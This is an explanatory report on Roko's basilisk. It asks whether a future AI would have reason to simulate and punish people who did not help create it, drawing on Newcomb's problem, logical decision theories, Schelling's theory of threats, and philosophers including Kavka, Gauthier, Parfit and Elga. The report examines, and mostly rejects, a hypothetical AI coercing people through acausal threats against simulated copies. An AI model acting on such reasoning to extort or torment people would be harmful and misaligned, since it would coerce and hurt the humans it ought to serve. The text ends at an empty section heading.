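# Would a future AI have reason to simulate and punish people who did not help create it?

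## The question and the ideas it rests on

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful future AI. A user named Roko proposed it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko argued that the AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had done too little to create it, because people who expected the punishment would do more. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument held, just hearing it would put a person in danger.

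A person chooses now whether to help create an AI that may later exist. If it does exist, it can harm that person, or a simulated copy of that person, but it cannot change what the person did. Punishing would also use resources, at the very least computing power that the AI could have used for something else. The question is whether such an AI would have any reason to punish.

This report calls the AI the punisher and the person it might punish the target. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation. A threat is a declared or expected policy of harming someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm also leaves the one who does it worse off. A simulated copy is a computed duplicate of a person, assumed for the sake of argument to be conscious and to think as the person does.

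### Three separate questions

Discussions of the basilisk often conflate three questions that have different answers. The first is whether the AI could punish anyone, which depends on whether it could reconstruct a dead person from the traces they left, whether the reconstruction would feel anything, and whether hurting it would amount to hurting the person. The second is whether an AI that could punish people would have a reason to do so. The third is whether a person alive today has a reason to comply.

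An AI that could copy every human who ever lived might have no reason to torment any of them. Even if an AI would punish a person for not helping to create it, she might reasonably refuse, for instance because she thinks that particular AI is very unlikely to be built. Someone might also help out of fear of an AI that would never punish her, because she acts on what she expects it to do and could be mistaken.

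This report is about the second question, whether the AI would have a reason to simulate and punish people. It assumes that the answer to the first is yes. The third matters only where it affects the second, but it affects it considerably, because making a threat gains nothing if nobody obeys it.

The obvious answer to the second question is no. Yudkowsky gave this answer in 2014, arguing that once the AI exists, carrying out the punishment uses up resources and gains it nothing, since the future cannot cause the past. The question remains open because of a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, over whether an agent should ever accept a loss now for the sake of something that has already happened or failed to happen.

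### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. The contents of the boxes can no longer change.

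| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is good, her result will nearly always be one of the two on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and of those two, taking one box pays $999,000 more.

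Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, counting only what the act causes. A follower of CDT compares her options with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, because her choice cannot change them. If *p* is the probability that the box contains $1,000,000, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is true for any value of *p*, so she takes both.

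Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its follower reads along the diagonal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, and with that figure the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

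So she takes one box. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because with these amounts of money, taking one box has the higher expected value under EDT whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

People who take one box usually end up rich, and people who take both usually do not. Defenders of CDT accept this but deny that it settles which choice is rational. Their standard reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can face situations where irrational people prosper. They can also concede that someone who expects to face the predictor would do well to become disposed to take one box beforehand, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

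With enough warning, a CDT agent has good reason to make a commitment, which means binding itself to a later act before the other party chooses, so that it will carry out the act even when doing so no longer benefits it. But the punishing AI's target chooses before the AI exists. An AI that considers only what its acts cause therefore had no earlier chance to influence the target by committing to punish.

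Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the charge that Newcomb's problem is rigged. They agree that a problem can be rigged. A predictor could reward only agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a sound basis for decisions. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards the choice, however the agent reached it, so anyone can collect the million by being predictably willing to leave the $1,000. The reply has some force, although it will not persuade someone who thinks a past forecast should not count in a present choice.

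### Logical decision theories

Yudkowsky and Soares do not side with EDT either, and a second puzzle shows why. It is set in a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. An agent who would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to start. Under standard EDT she abstains, because finding herself smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion (some refinements of EDT avoid this result). But abstaining does not affect whether she has the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure for no benefit, whereas under CDT she smokes.

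The agent Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind takes one box and also smokes. They treat the two cases differently because the predictor worked out her decision by modelling her reasoning, whereas the lesion involves no such model. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but they cannot both be correct and show different answers. The agent's decision and an accurate forecast of it are related in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function, so that the behaviour of both depends on its output.

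Theories built on this idea are called logical decision theories. They take into account every place where something runs or predicts the agent's decision procedure. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes the principle as deciding as though one were choosing the logical output of one's decision algorithm. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) were the versions in circulation when Roko wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) came later.

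None of this requires an agent to change the past. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares denies that he personally can control the past. He claims that his decision procedure may run in more than one place (in his head today and, in a simplified form, in a predictor's model of him yesterday) and that it controls what comes after each run.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Roko's scenario is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to Newcomb's problem in that both parties want something. Newcomb's problem has only one chooser, and the predictor has no interests of its own. In LessWrong's example of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get $10 each, and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

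Now suppose a CDT agent plays against an exact copy of herself, who is in a separate room and cannot communicate with her. She treats the copy's move as a fixed fact that she does not know. Defecting earns her $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. She therefore defects, the copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets $1.

An agent who follows a logical decision theory knows that she and her copy reason identically and so will make the same choice. That rules out the $15 and $0 outcomes, so she compares $10 with $1 and cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperating would be strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's move in place of the predictor's forecast.

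Exact copies are rare, and the argument weakens as the resemblance does. LessWrong's condition for cooperation between two TDT agents is that both actually run TDT and that this is common knowledge between them. The condition is strict because an agent might cooperate with a player who only seems to reason as she does. If that player defects, she gets nothing and the other player gets $15.

Looser resemblance may still matter in large groups. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives voting as perhaps the most realistic case, since a large electorate probably contains at least some people who decide much as any given voter does. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes a twenty-player game used by Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for this kind of reasoning. Each player may ask for a billion dollars, but the prize is paid only if exactly one player asks. If all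 twenty reason alike and reach a definite yes or no, nobody wins. Their best shared rule is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives them about a 38% chance that somebody collects. Each player is choosing a policy, knowing that the others are choosing the same one.

### Influence that runs through a prediction

People constantly act on predictions of each other, even without boxes or copies. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares gives an example from his time at Google. He sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each of them a little differently, according to what he thought that person would find appealing. The lead's decision came after the pitch and could not have caused it, but the pitch still depended on how the lead was going to decide. For example, a lead who predictably rejects anything without a cost estimate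 will tend to receive pitches that include one.

Influence of this kind is acausal when it runs through one agent's prediction or model of another, with no causal path from the act to the result. The office case only approximates this. Colleagues have learned from the lead's past decisions what to expect, and turning down a bad pitch today protects a reputation that will be useful later, so a follower of CDT can explain most of what happens.

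Soares's other example involves no future dealings. A shy candidate goes to a single job interview for a post worth $100,000. People who are going to be timid in the interview look shy on the way in, and people who are going to be bold look confident. Confident-looking candidates get the job whatever they then do. Shy-looking ones get nothing if they are timid, and if they are bold they get laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interview has begun, timidity never does worse than boldness. But a candidate who will choose timidity for that reason looks shy on the way in and never gets the job. Soares adds the condition that a candidate who was going to act differently must have given off different signals; mere correlation is not enough.

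In acausal trade, two agents who cannot communicate or observe each other each predict what the other wants and provide it, because each expects the other to do so on the same condition. One of them may live in the other's future. One worry is that the later agent could accept what the earlier one provides and give nothing in return. The answer on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and provided nothing, so the trade depends on how well the earlier agent can predict the later one.

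In Roko's scenario, the human is the predictor. She decides whether to help based on a guess about what the AI will do, and the AI acts after she has chosen. Her help corresponds to the million dollars, and the resources the AI would save by not punishing her correspond to the $1,000. An AI that follows CDT would save the resources. An AI that follows a logical decision theory considers which policy it would benefit most from her having predicted, and might therefore punish her if she did not help.

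The parallel is imperfect because an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind normally gets the million, while a punisher uses resources on punishment only when the target has refused and the threat has already failed. The target may also choose according to a general policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) resist extortion.

### Why a benevolent AI might want to exist sooner

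The comparison assumes that the target's help is worth something to the AI. Roko had in mind an AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and an AI that served Fred's volition would follow his wish for the diamond rather than his mistaken request.

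An AI with goals like these would have reason to want to exist sooner, since it could prevent harms that would otherwise occur each year. Bostrom (2003) argues more generally in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay means fewer good lives are lived, and on plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. Roko concluded that a highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible and would therefore value anything that pushed people to help create it.

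Bostrom himself concluded that utilitarians should care more about maximising the probability that humanity eventually colonises space than about how soon it does. An AI that agreed with him would prefer careful builders to fast ones. Roko's scenario partly allows for this, because the people in danger are those who knew of risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their spare income to reducing them. Whether the AI puts speed or safety first, people's help is useful to it. But if it acts on what people would want on reflection, it must, unlike an indifferent machine, count the suffering of those it punishes as a loss by its own standards.

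## 1960 to 1994: When is a threat believed, and is it rational to carry it out?

The problem of a punishment that leaves the punisher worse off is much older than the debate about AI. Nuclear weapons made it urgent. A government that threatens to answer an attack with a nuclear strike hopes never to launch one, and if the attack comes anyway, launching will not undo it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gave a general account of such cases. He defined a threat as an assertion that, if the other party behaves in a certain way, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes.

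He separated threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him but would prefer not to, she is making a threat, and the trespasser has some reason to doubt her. An AI that wanted people to suffer for its own satisfaction would likewise want to punish them anyway, so its motive would be easy to explain. The puzzle is whether an AI that would prefer not to punish people could still have a reason to do it.

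### A threat with three outcomes

Suppose a threatener wants something from a target. He moves first, and can comply or refuse. If he refuses, she can punish him or let it go. The payoffs, which are only illustrative, are:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| He complies | 5 | −2 |
| He refuses and she lets it go | 0 | 0 |
| He refuses and she punishes him | −1 | −10 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting at the end. Suppose he has already refused. She gets −1 if she punishes him and 0 if she lets it go, so she lets it go. He can work this out before he moves, so he expects 0 from refusing and −2 from complying. He refuses, and both get 0. Her threat is not credible, even though the punishment would be terrible for him and would lower her payoff by only 1.

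Now suppose that before he chooses, she deposits a stake worth 2 with a third party, who will keep it if she lets a refusal go. If he refused, she would get −2 for letting it go and −1 for punishing, so she would punish. He can work this out, and refusing would now get him −10, so he complies. She gets 5, recovers her stake and punishes nobody. She gains by making it worse for herself to let a refusal go, and any stake above 1 would have the same effect.

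A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if he refuses. He does not have to be certain. If *q* is the probability that she would punish him, refusing is worth −10*q* to him, which is worse than the −2 he gets by complying whenever *q* is above 1/5.

Let *c* be the probability that he complies once she has bound herself. Binding herself is then worth 5*c* − (1 − *c*), or 6*c* − 1, and leaving herself free is worth 0. So she does better by binding herself if *c* is above 1/6.

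Schelling used games of this kind to dispute a claim by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. If punishing lowered the threatener's payoff by 100 instead of 1, a target who believed her would still comply, because he would still be choosing between −10 and −2. Her loss matters because he might not comply. With a loss of 100, binding herself to punish is worthwhile only if the chance of compliance is above about 95%. Schelling acknowledged that even a fully committed threat may fail because someone makes a mistake.

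A threat gives its target no reason to comply if he expects to be punished whatever he does. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise to spare him if he complies. A punishing AI would therefore have to spare the people who helped create it, and its targets would have to believe that it would.

### Binding oneself in time

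Schelling collected many ways to do what the stake does in the example. A driver can go so fast that others can see she cannot stop. A threatener can sign a contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat, or give sadists the power to punish. She can also pretend to want revenge so badly that she would punish even at a loss to herself, although Schelling remarked that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

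His strangest example comes from a history of India by Mountstuart Elphinstone. The Bhats and Charans of western India, whom people revered as bards, carried bullion through country where a strong armed escort would not have been enough to protect it. If robbers approached, the bard announced that he would wound himself, and if they persisted he would gash his limbs and finally stab himself in the heart. The robbers usually turned back because they feared being responsible for a sacred man's death. According to Elphinstone, the bards never hesitated to die, because the standing of their whole caste depended on their willingness to do so.

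Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns the last point at which one of the parties could still have prevented an accident. A good commitment leaves that chance with the target. An AI could not use these methods of commitment against people who lived before it, because they would have made their choices before it existed and only the AI could still prevent the punishment.

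Schelling thought a target's best defence was to carry out the forbidden act before the threat is made, which leaves the threatener with neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. Ordinary targets have to act quickly to do this, but people who decline to help build an AI do it without trying, because they act before the AI exists to threaten them. He also listed being out of reach of messages as a defence, and nobody can receive a message from an AI that does not exist.

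Delegation is the one method that could work in time. Builders alive today could announce that they are programming an AI to punish everyone who refuses to help them, and then program it that way. The builders would make the threat, and the AI would carry it out as their agent. This is a coherent account of why an AI might punish people, but the builders have the incentive to threaten, and the AI punishes because they programmed it to. In Roko's scenario, the AI is supposed to find its own reason to punish.

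Schelling wrote that once a threat fails, it has no value as a deterrent, only the commitment remains to motivate the punishment, and both sides have an interest in undoing that commitment. An AI that never made a commitment does not have even that motive to punish.

### Empty threats and the chain store

The German economist Reinhard Selten turned the point about empty threats into a formal test. Game theory's basic solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The three-outcome game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the target refuses and the threatener would not punish any refusal. In the other, she plans to punish any refusal and he complies. The second is an equilibrium because complying is his best response to her plan, and she gains nothing by changing the plan since she never has to carry it out if he complies.

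Selten introduced a stricter condition, subgame perfection, in 1965, according to Econlib. Each player's plan must be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. A refusal is one such point, and punishing it would give the threatener −1 instead of 0. The second equilibrium therefore fails the test, which leaves only the one in which the threat is empty.

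Even the weaker Nash condition does little to justify punishment by an AI that looks back at what people did. The plan to punish takes no resources only if everyone complies. Most people who hear that an AI might punish them one day will presumably do nothing about it, and the AI would have to use resources to punish each of them.

A threatener who will meet more targets seems to have a reason to carry out its threats, because it has a reputation to protect. Selten (1978) examined this idea in *The chain store paradox*, using a chain with branches in 20 towns and one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, each knowing what happened before. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor 1. If it enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both earn nothing.

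Fighting early seems sensible, because the chain would earn 85 if it fought the first three entrants and frightened off the other 17. But in the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to frighten, so it will share the market there whatever it has done before. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town cannot deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40.

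Selten's paradox is that he found the argument valid but its conclusion hard to believe. In the abstract of his 1974 working paper, he suggested that explaining people's actual behavior would require a theory of limited rationality, in which they do not follow the reasoning all the way back.

### Punishing in front of an audience

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, offered another explanation, in which the players are rational but not fully informed. They added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to Selten's game. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) developed a similar account in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. If an ordinary chain shares the market once, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later competitor enters. If it fights, competitors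 cannot rule out that it is the aggressive kind. An ordinary chain therefore fights in the early towns to preserve this doubt, and competitors who foresee this stay out even if they think the chain is probably ordinary. The effect weakens only towards the end, when too few towns remain to make fighting worthwhile. Trockel (1986), reviewing the debate, treated the credibility of threats as its crucial point.

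Punishing a refuser can be rational even if it makes each later target only slightly more likely to comply. Suppose the threatener in the three-outcome game faces a series of targets who can all see what happens to the others. Punishing one refuser lowers her payoff by 1, and each later target who complies raises it by 5. If we ignore the losses from punishing later refusers, punishing raises her expected payoff if it increases one later target's chance of complying by more than 20 percentage points. With ten later targets, an increase of just over 2 points for each is enough.

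This is a real reason to punish, even for an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), because the punishment causes the later compliance. But it depends on targets who have yet to choose. If the choice is whether to help create the AI, everyone has chosen before the AI can punish anyone. Similarly, if all 20 competitors had opened their shops before the chain could respond to the first, the chain would have no one left to deter.

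An AI might still punish past offenders to frighten others into obedience, whether people who are alive once it exists or other AIs. Schelling's conditions for using reputation this way suggest that this would be a poor method. The present issue must be continuous with later ones, and the effect of the punishment must be clearly visible. A simulation running on the AI's own computers would be invisible unless the AI showed it to people. Those who saw it would learn how the AI treats people who failed to help create it, but nobody will again have to choose whether to help create it. Punishing someone who was resisting the AI would deter resistance more directly.

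The reputation argument would fit better if a series of AIs each needed human help to be built. An early AI that cared about its successors could then punish people who had refused to help build it, as a warning to those deciding whether to help build the next one. This is possible, but it requires assumptions that Roko's scenario does not contain, and the last AI in the series would have no such reason to punish anyone.

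In these models, a reputation starts from the targets' uncertainty about whether the AI is vengeful. A person who thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it is would comply in the three-outcome game before any AI had done anything. An AI that turned out not to be vengeful would benefit from her help, but it would have no reason to carry out the punishment she feared, because it would keep that benefit anyway and punishing the people who didn't help would use up resources.

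### Kavka on intending and acting

The game theorists mostly tried to work out what a rational threatener would do. A group of philosophers asked whether a good reason for intending to punish is also a good reason for punishing.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nation that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat will deter the enemy only if the nation really intends to carry it out. Retaliation would kill huge numbers of innocent people, but the intention will probably prevent the attack without killing anyone. So it seems right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka remarked that such "evil" intentions "may pave the road to heaven".

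An agent cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful. A rational and morally good leader knows that if an attack came, she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. She therefore expects that she would not, and someone who expects not to do something does not sincerely intend to do it. Kavka concluded that she could acquire the intention only by corrupting herself, so that she would no longer see those reasons if an attack came.

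Like her, an AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would count the suffering of the people it punished as a loss. But she can corrupt herself before the enemy decides. If the AI changed its values after it came into existence, the change would come too late to have caused anyone to help create it.

David Lewis, who had linked the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem, took the same side. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), he treated the moral paradox and the paradox about rationality together, arguing that when the stakes are high enough, an irrational means is also morally wrong. He added that not every case of deterrence raises the paradox.

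Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 poses the problem without the morality or the enemy. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin will make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account, or not, before you drink, so drinking cannot affect whether you get it.

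Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But drinking at eight in the morning brings you only the illness. Kavka held that you would then have no reason to drink, and that if you know this at midnight, you cannot sincerely intend to. The puzzle closely resembles Newcomb's problem, and *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein, 2003) compares the two. In both, the person wants one temperament while someone is judging her and another when she acts.

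### Gauthier's defence and his retreat

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier rejected the separation between intending and acting. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he defended deterrence as rational, including carrying out a threat that had failed to deter. As Dworkin describes the disagreement in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis treat making a nuclear threat and carrying it out as separate questions, while Gauthier holds that if making the threat was rational, carrying it out needs no further justification.

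In the three-outcome game, suppose the threatener thinks the chance of compliance is one half. Binding herself to punish refusal then has an expected value of 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, compared with 0 if she makes no threat. On Gauthier's 1984 view, it is therefore rational for her to threaten. If the target refuses and the situation is otherwise as she understood it, she should confirm that her calculation was sound and punish him.

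Gauthier gave this up ten years later in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the help. The neighbour knows this and does not help, so each harvests alone. Both would be better off if the first farmer could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help.

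Gauthier thought that a way of reasoning that leaves both farmers worse off cannot be the rational one. He held that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if she uses it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. On this view, it can be rational for her to keep a commitment even when breaking it would be better from that moment on, but only if keeping it leaves her better off than she would have expected to be had she never made it.

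| Case | With no commitment | After keeping the commitment | Rational to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a neighbour's help | He harvests alone | He has had help and given it, which is better | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | No money and no illness | A million dollars and a day's illness, which is better | Yes |
| Punishing a refusal in the three-outcome game | 0 | −1, which is worse | No |

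So Gauthier would drink the toxin. He argued that if nothing else would convince the scholar, it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth, set to deliver the toxin at eight. If that is worth doing, he thought, it must be better to decide to drink and get a night's sleep. Someone who agrees with Kavka can accept that the couch is worthwhile, because it removes the choice, and still deny that an untied person has any reason to drink.

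Gauthier's condition gives the opposite result for threats. His example is a lane that two farms share. One neighbour stops helping with the upkeep because he expects the other to maintain it alone if she has to. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he still refuses to help and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone, as she would have done without the threat. Unlike an assurance, which has to be honoured after it has worked, a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a failed threat of this kind is normally irrational, and that a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make one.

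Gauthier was not entirely comfortable with this result, because it also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose the first farmer would get 5 by harvesting alone. If he gets his neighbour's help and returns it, he has a 0.8 probability of ending up with 8, and otherwise he ends up with 0. An assurance he always keeps gives him 6.4 on average, so he should want to give one. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so by Gauthier's condition he should break it. The neighbour would need an unconditional assurance, because he expects 10 if the farmer is sure to return his help, 9 if he does not help at all, and 8 if the farmer returns it only when lucky.

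The obvious fix is to judge a commitment by what the agent knew when she made it. That was in effect Gauthier's rule in 1984, and it would make it rational to carry out failed threats too. He later rejected the rule because a threat's failure is new information. The threatener thought that threatening was her best option, but the refusal showed her that it wasn't, and she would be ignoring this if she carried out the threat. Gauthier's earlier rule is close to the one behind updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned how things turned out. A defender of UDT would say he should have kept it.

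Gauthier still thought it could be rational to carry out a threat. Suppose a firm has a general policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose it money, even after allowing for its reputation. Gauthier held that the firm is still rational to retaliate if the policy as a whole has left it better off than it would have been without one. In the three-outcome game, suppose a threatener has a policy towards ten targets, of whom four comply and six refuse. She gains 20 from the policy and loses 6, so she is 14 better off than without it, and on this view she should punish all six. If only one had complied, she would gain 5 and lose 9, so she would be 4 worse off and should not punish the nine who refused.

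A critic can object that once the four have complied, punishing the six still loses 6 and gains nothing. But even if Gauthier is right about policies, his argument does not obviously apply to the punishing AI. If the AI adopts the policy after everyone has chosen whether to help, adopting it brings no help, and each punishment leaves the AI 1 worse off than if it had no policy. The policy can have a net benefit only if the AI may credit it with help that people gave because they predicted it. Gauthier's firm, by contrast, benefits because its competitors know about a policy it already has.

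His distinction between assurances and threats makes it easier to justify an AI that rewards the people who helped create it than one that punishes the people who did not. If they helped because they expected a reward, the AI is rather like the farmer whose harvest is in, and rewarding them could still leave it better off than if they had never helped. The comparison is loose, since the AI gave them no assurance. But by the same comparison, punishment is harder to justify, because the AI would use resources to harm people who had given it nothing.

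### Parfit on useful dispositions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit agreed with Gauthier that it can be good for a person to be disposed to act against her own interests, but he denied that this makes the acts rational. In a case in Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*, an armed robber threatens to start shooting a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats have no effect on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational and must be for the plan to work.

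Another of his cases is about a threatener and her target on a desert island, each able to see what the other is disposed to do. Parfit (2001) returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, under the name Your Fatal Threat. The threatener has a bomb and becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out her threats whatever the consequences. She hopes to make the target her slave by repeatedly threatening to set off the bomb. The target's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who takes no notice of threats. She can see this change, so it should stop her from making any more threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, she tells him that she will blow them both to pieces unless he gives her a coconut.

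He had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire, then he should refuse to give her the coconut, even though he knows that she will kill them both. Parfit thought this plainly false. Losing one coconut is much better than dying, and that remains true even though the disposition was rational to acquire. Parfit reported that Gauthier had once accepted the conclusion and had later revised his view.

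The same reasoning applies to her. It may have been rational for her to become a threat-fulfiller, because a target who gives in to threats would have worked for her. Once he has ignored her threat, setting off the bomb gains her nothing and kills her. If her disposition is strong enough, she will set it off anyway, but the disposition only explains her act and doesn't give her a reason for it.

The island case is closer to Roko's scenario than most examples in this literature because each person responds to what the other is disposed to do. It also shows that the target of a threat can adopt a policy too, which logical decision theorists later developed into an argument for refusing threats. And it shows what can happen if both sides fix their dispositions and neither gives way. But the two people on the island can see each other and change their dispositions in time to influence each other.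 The AI's disposition to punish could have influenced people in the past only if they had predicted it.

Parfit's distinction also allows for an AI that is disposed to punish but has no reason to. Its builders might have given it the disposition, or its training might have produced it by accident. If a capable AI found such a disposition in itself and could alter its own program, it could remove the disposition before acting on it, which the drugged man cannot do. On Parfit's view, it would have good reason to do so.

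## 2003 to early 2010: Threats against simulated copies

In Schelling's examples, the target of a threat always knows that he is the one who has to choose and that nothing bad has happened to him yet. In the 2000s, philosophers and people who wrote about AI began to discuss threats that involve creating copies of the target who have the same experiences as he does, so that he can't be sure of either.

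The best-known version of the underlying idea is Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated people, and anyone with experiences like theirs should think she is probably simulated. Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that can run them run many, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument is relevant to threats because it implies that a person is more likely to be a copy when there are more copies, and a threatener who can make copies can raise their number.

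### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagined Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. Dr. Evil receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. It says that the Force has made a duplicate of him and put the duplicate in a replica of the battlestation, where his experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. The duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he does not.

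The Force cannot reach Dr. Evil himself, so he could ignore the threat if he knew he was the original. But the duplicate also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and feels just as safe, so whoever reads the message cannot tell from his memories which of the two he is. Elga concluded that he should think it equally likely that he is either one, and that he should surrender because his evil plans are not worth the risk of torture.

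The general rule is Elga's indifference principle. Someone who is sure that her world contains several people whose experiences are indistinguishable from hers should give the same probability to being each of them. The rule applies only within one possible world. It applies to Dr. Evil because the Force has given him reason to believe that his duplicate exists. An ordinary person has no reason to believe that her world contains a brain in a vat with her experiences, so the rule does not require her to give even odds to being one.

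Elga's argument for equal probabilities uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake up in the same state, each knowing the whole procedure. Elga made three claims about what someone who wakes up like this should believe:

- He should think heads 10% likely.
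- If he learned that he was Al, he should still think heads 10% likely.
- If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should still think heads 10% likely.

Only one set of probabilities satisfies all three.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

The last claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga described a version in which only one of the two wakes up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of these things has happened, but Elga argued that he has learned nothing about the coin, because someone would have woken up in exactly this state either way. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and he would be just as confident when it had landed tails.

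Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) call the reasoning circular because an assertion in Elga's third thought experiment is justified only if one already accepts the indifference principle. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Betting on a fair die is a risk with known odds, whereas Dr. Evil might have no odds to go on. These are serious objections to the figure of one half, but the threat can work without it. If the torture is bad enough, Dr. Evil has a reason to surrender as long as he cannot dismiss the possibility that he is the duplicate.

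### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

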